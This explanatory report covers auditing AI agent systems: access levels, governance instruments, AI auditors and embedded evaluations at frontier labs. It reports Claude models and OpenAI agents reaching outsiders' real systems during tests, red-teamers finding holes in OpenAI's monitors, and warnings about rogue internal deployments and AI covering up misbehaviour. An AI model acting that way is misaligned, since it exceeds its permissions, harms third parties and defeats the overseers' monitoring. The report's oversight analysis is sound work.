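The case for exempting the companies is that they meant to run simulations, and accidentally reaching strangers' computers doesn't obviously turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. A broad reading of the law might also discourage companies from running dangerous tests that reveal what their models can do, or from disclosing what went wrong.

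However, the exemption exists because work inside a laboratory affects few people outside it, and that reason no longer applies once an agent breaks into someone else's system. The argument for an exemption is also much weaker if the company was already selling the model the agent used, because the test then didn't take place before the model's release, and the duties to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents already applied.

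Even if the exemption applied, the companies would still have some legal duties. Under the Act, exempt research must still follow other EU law, and the owners of the hacked systems may have claims under national law. It is unsettled whether the Commission can use the AI Act to examine how a company contains its tests. The answer could determine whether audits of agents include regulatory checks of test environments or leave those environments to the company.

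### The instruments side by side

| Instrument and issuer | Binding? | What it covers | Multi-step action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for agentic AI, version 1.5 (IMDA, Singapore) | No | An organisation and the agents it deploys | Addresses limits, approvals, workflow tests and monitoring directly, mostly without pass marks | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it |
| AIUC-1 (AIUC) | No, unless a contract requires it | A specified agent system | Controls, logs and quarterly tests of tool calls; human approval is optional | AIUC tests and certifies; accredited auditors assess controls |
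| SOC 2 (AICPA) | No, unless a contract requires it | A company's controls over the system it describes | Only where the company's own controls address it | An independent accountant |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO and IEC) | No, unless a contract requires it | An organisation's management of AI | Left to the organisation's risk assessment | A certification body |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative (NIST, United States) | No | A programme to develop standards and protocols | Research on agents' security and identity | Nobody; it has no requirements to check |
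| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | Yes | A model and its provider | Indirectly, through tests and systemic risks | The European Commission |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | From December 2027 or August 2028 | A system in a listed use or regulated product | General duties on logs, oversight and robustness | Mostly the provider, with national authorities able to investigate |

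## Who can audit an agent system, and what access do they need?

If a shop's bank asks for an audit of the shop's refund agent, the shop has to decide what the auditor may see. An auditor who can only message the agent as a customer will miss faults that appear in the logs, and the logs don't show faults in code that has never run. Outside auditors also depend on the audited company for access, and often for their fee and permission to publish.

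### Four levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can conclude | A refund failure that only this access reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the product | How the agent treats test customers and what reaches them | The log records a refund as paid, but the money never reaches the customer |
| Logs | What the system recorded about real runs | A payment left at 10:02, and staff approved it at 10:05 |
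| Configuration and source code | What the system would do in situations that haven't arisen | If the approval service is silent for 30 minutes, the harness treats the refund as approved |
| Interviews and internal records | How people use the system and what managers knew | Five employees approve refunds with one colleague's login |

An auditor who has access only to the product can buy fifty cheap items, return them and check whether the refunds arrive. A missing refund proves a failure. If all fifty arrive, that proves little, because even if 1% of refunds go missing, a test of fifty has only about a 40% chance of including one.

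Logs let the auditor check every payment in a month, as long as they contain the necessary fields. Source code shows what happens when the approval service fails, even if it never has, but not how the model will interpret a particular message. Interviews can reveal that several employees share a login, which appears in the logs as a single user.

Auditors with more privileged access still need the other kinds. An auditor who has the code but no logs can tell that the 30-minute rule exists, but not whether it has ever released a payment. The audit report should therefore state what access each conclusion is based on.

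Developers of frontier models have mostly offered outsiders something close to product access. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late and too narrow. It says that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may notice it is being tested. Its example is the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development than such tests do.

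### When the parts belong to different firms

Suppose the shop rents its model from one company, its harness from another and its payment tool from a third. The shop owes a customer 140 euros and pays it twice. The model company can show that the model requested one payment. The harness company logged that request and an automatic retry after a timeout. The payment company received two valid requests and paid both. Each part worked as its maker intended, but nobody had agreed which company should recognise a repeated request.

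An audit of any one firm could miss this fault. To trace it, the auditor needs records from all three firms, with a common identifier for the payment. The shop's contracts may not give its auditor a right to those records. If one firm refuses to share them, the auditor can still report that the customer was paid twice, but may not be able to determine the cause.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by an evaluation partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. An auditor would have needed access to both the environment and the model to discover the connection and see what Claude would do with it.

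The shop can ask each supplier for audit rights, a shared payment identifier and notice of changes. A small shop has little bargaining power with a large model company, so it may have to accept a report from that company's own auditor. It can still test the connections itself with the timeout case from its test plan.

### A prototype for third-party assurance

Access is of little use to an auditor without a procedure for examining the organisation, which the prototype by Kim and colleagues provides. Its four parts are the interview questions, the maturity matrix, a responsibility matrix and a report template. The responsibility matrix sets out how far each group, including leaders, developers, users and affected communities, is involved at every stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it. The report template, modelled on business accounting, is for the findings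 and recommended improvements.

For the refund agent, the responsibility matrix might make the head of customer service responsible for reviewing refused claims every month. The assessor would ask her whether she does this, check her review records, grade the practice, and recommend a fix if there are no records.

The researchers applied the prototype themselves to the document-tagging tool and the housing-allocation tool. They then interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to a system. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

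A trial this small shows that the people who designed the procedure can carry it out, but not that other assessors would give the same grades. The outside experts judged how usable and effective the framework seemed, which is weaker evidence than watching them use it. Even if all six had approved of it and were a random sample of such experts, up to 39% of the wider group could still disagree. The trial is also weak evidence about workflows, because neither tool, as the paper describes it, acts in steps like the refund agent.

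Kim and colleagues accept that the framework needs larger and longer studies. A useful study would have two teams separately assess the same agent after its owner planted some organisational faults, such as complaints that never reach the developers. The researchers could then see whether the teams found the faults and whether their grades agreed.

### Internal transcripts and set questions

A tester who asks a model fixed questions knows what good answers look like, can repeat the questions or put them to other models, and can calculate a failure rate from a known number of trials. But the test covers only failures that someone anticipated, and the model may recognise the test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) uses fixed evaluations like these for known risks, alongside monitoring during training and use. It also uses adversarial auditing to stress-test the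 model's alignment.

A transcript records what a model did in an actual run, so reviewers can find behaviour that nobody thought to test for and see the conditions in which it occurred. They don't know how many failures they missed, so their count is only a minimum.

An investigation can miss incidents if it leaves out some transcripts, as happened when Anthropic searched for its hacking incidents. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

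Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

It is reassuring that the wider search found all four known incidents again, but with so few incidents to test it on, the search could still miss about half of all similar ones, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

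### METR's plan for unreleased models

METR's planned alignment assessment at OpenAI addresses this problem by examining the company's records and looking for what they leave out. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the assessment, which covers OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

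To survey misbehaviour in the run, METR will be able to sample both the model's attempts during training and testing and OpenAI's records of what its monitors flagged. METR will also test whether those records understate the risk, by searching for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed and by running experiments on checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) to try to bring out bad behaviour. METR chooses its own priorities, but only within the selected run and the agreed access.

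OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another assessment of its monitors, for which METR published a proposal in October 2026. That same month, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. These findings are a good reason to test the monitors again, since a clean monitoring record means less if an agent can avoid the monitor.

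For the refund agent, an auditor could estimate what the records miss with a method that biologists use to count animals. If one search finds *a* wrong refunds, an independent search finds *b*, and *c* of them appear in both, the total is roughly

N ≈ (a × b) ÷ c

Suppose the shop's monitor found 40 wrong refunds and the auditor found 30, including 20 that the monitor also found. The estimated total is 60. The two searches found 50 different wrong refunds, so about ten remain undiscovered. But if both searches miss the same kind of error, perhaps because neither handles messages in Polish, the estimate will be too low.

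METR's access has varied greatly between assignments. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", agents running without human knowledge.

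A later review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based on much less information, drawing only on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers with such access can find gaps in the company's argument, but they can't tell whether the company left out evidence against it. Anthropic announced employee-level access for METR in October (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*), but Jurkovic and colleagues had started before then and didn't have this access.

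### AI systems as auditors

Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, which would take one person about 85 working years to read at one minute each. AI auditors are therefore hard to avoid at this scale, and audits need a way to check their findings.

*EAIR*, a study by Ma and colleagues of failures between agents in simulated companies, gives its auditor roughly the second level of access. The auditor receives the messages, tool calls and results of a run, along with the company's policies and permissions, but no source code. The researchers remove labels that would reveal which failure they were looking for.

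The auditor has to support each finding with specific steps in the record. In the compensation example, it must identify the payments, show that together they exceeded the cap, and explain how the division of work between the service agents contributed. Reporting that several agents seem too generous isn't enough. The auditor also has to specify what a repair must achieve.

Software first checks that the report has the right form and that every cited step exists. A separate assessment then decides whether those steps prove the violation. A finding that fails is kept only as a lead. This is a good standard for the refund agent too, because an auditor can cite a real log entry in support of a false conclusion. The checks guard against unsupported accusations better than against missed failures, because they cover only what the auditor reports.

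A different agent repairs the workflow, this time with access to the code, and another reviews the repair before the researchers run the workflow again. Separating these jobs keeps the repairing agent from approving its own work, but it helps much less if all the agents tend to miss the same problems.

*EAIR*'s auditor works after the run, but one that raises an alarm during the run could stop an error before it spreads. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, AgentForesight-7B, to do this. After each step, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm, based only on the run so far. An alarm names the step and the agent that went wrong.

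They trained and tested it on about 2,300 runs by teams of agents on mathematics, programming, and research tasks that required tools. The main results on the runs held back for testing were:

| Auditor | Good runs with a false alarm | Failed runs where it named the exact step | Combined score (exact-step F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 2.4% | 59.5% | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best rival | 43.2% | 54.0% | 46.6 |

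The small model's main advantage is that it interrupts only 2.4% of good runs, but even that would be a nuisance at the shop's scale. If 100 of 10,000 monthly refunds contain a decisive error, the model would identify the right step in about 60 of them and interrupt about 240 good runs. Staff would see four false alarms for every correctly located error, compared with about 79 if the shop used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

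The lead was much smaller, 48.7 against 41.8 in combined score, on the tool-based tasks, which are the closest to refunds. AgentForesight-7B scored close to 80 on mathematics and programming, where a wrong step is easier to locate.

AgentForesight-7B also appeared to do well on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. It named the exact step of the error in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages can't come from the same number of runs. The simplest fractions that fit are 15 of 26 for AgentForesight-7B and 8 of 21 for GPT-4.1. If the scores leave out runs in which an auditor raised no alarm, they don't show how many errors each model missed altogether.

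The quality of AgentForesight-7B's evidence is also uncertain. Each alarm comes with a short reason, but the reported scores measure only whether the model names the right step and agent. In an example that Zhang and colleagues chose to show its strengths, it named the right agent but placed the error at step 5 instead of step 3. An alarm two steps late is still useful if the shop can stop the payment. If the error is the payment itself, even an alarm that names the right step comes too late, because the auditor sees a step only after the agent has taken it. The shop would still need its harness to hold large payments before they go through.

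### Errors that auditor and agent share

An AI auditor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent. When Claude reviews Claude's transcripts, the reasoning that led the agent to take an action may also lead the reviewer to excuse it. Anthropic's initial filter reduced this risk because a search for web addresses doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, but the risk remained for the transcripts that passed the filter.

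Shared errors can also distort an auditor's test results. In Zhang and colleagues' data, some failures had a planted error, so the researchers knew where it was. For natural failures, language models proposed the decisive step and other model calls voted on it. If those judges consistently overlook one kind of mistake, the auditor learns to overlook it too, without lowering its test score.

Using a model from a different company as the auditor may help, but models trained on similar material can still make the same mistakes. The shop can measure the problem by collecting real errors that were found without any model, through bank statements or customer complaints, and checking how many the auditor catches.

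An audit can also fail because the agent has tampered with the evidence. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and advised companies to protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. The refund agent should not have permission to edit the log its auditor reads.

### Payment, scope and publication

An auditor paid by the company it audits may worry about losing next year's work. AIUC has a related conflict because it combines testing, certification and insurance. Funding from other sources reduces the pressure on an auditor but may not remove it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but AI companies have also given it access and tokens (units of model use), which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering. A company that disliked a report could stop providing them.

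Some outside experts are closer to contractors than to independent auditors. OpenAI's pilot includes Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He welcomes the collaboration but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's help may make the models safer, but the public should give it less weight as an independent check.

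Who chooses the scope of an audit can matter as much as who pays for it. If the shop picks 50 refunds for the auditor to examine, it can pick 50 that were handled correctly. The auditor should choose the refunds from a complete list of payments, which the shop provides and the bank can confirm. METR's freedom to set priorities at OpenAI is valuable, but METR's conclusions will cover only one training run.

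Companies can also limit what auditors publish. Anthropic could veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The veto is still a weakness, because readers never learn about a review that a company has blocked. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

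In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers auditing a valuable role for outside groups, but worries that it is too early to talk about auditing the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about this risk that an outsider could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. She argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements based on hidden evidence. An older METR post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

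Her worry is justified for frontier models, where nobody has agreed on the criteria. It applies less to the refund agent, because an auditor can already check whether staff approved every refund above 200 euros before payment.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the evidence could speed up other developers. A published training method can't be made secret again, and if it helps less careful rivals, full publication could increase the risk the audit was meant to reduce.

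Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents support developers' concern about giving outsiders access.

Auditing from inside a developer also takes staff time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, plus the time of the OpenAI staff who help them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller, six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

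The pilots are meant to address these concerns without giving OpenAI control over the findings. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangements include a secure workplace on its premises, a dispute procedure, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

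Under a special rule for conversations with employees, Apollo can't publish what it learns unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a careless or mistaken remark, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that revealed the shop's shared login. Apollo may still tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

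These terms are better than an unrestricted veto, but narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than that pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, but praises the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to run the pilot voluntarily.

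A company's redactions are easier to accept when the auditor states how much they matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but the claim is explicit.

The shop has fewer secrets than a model developer because its approval rule has little value to a rival, though its customers' data needs protection. The auditor could work at the shop with read-only access to the logs and code, choose the refunds to examine, interview staff without their managers present, and send the report to the bank and the shop at the same time. The shop could correct factual errors and remove customers' names from the report but would have no right to block it.
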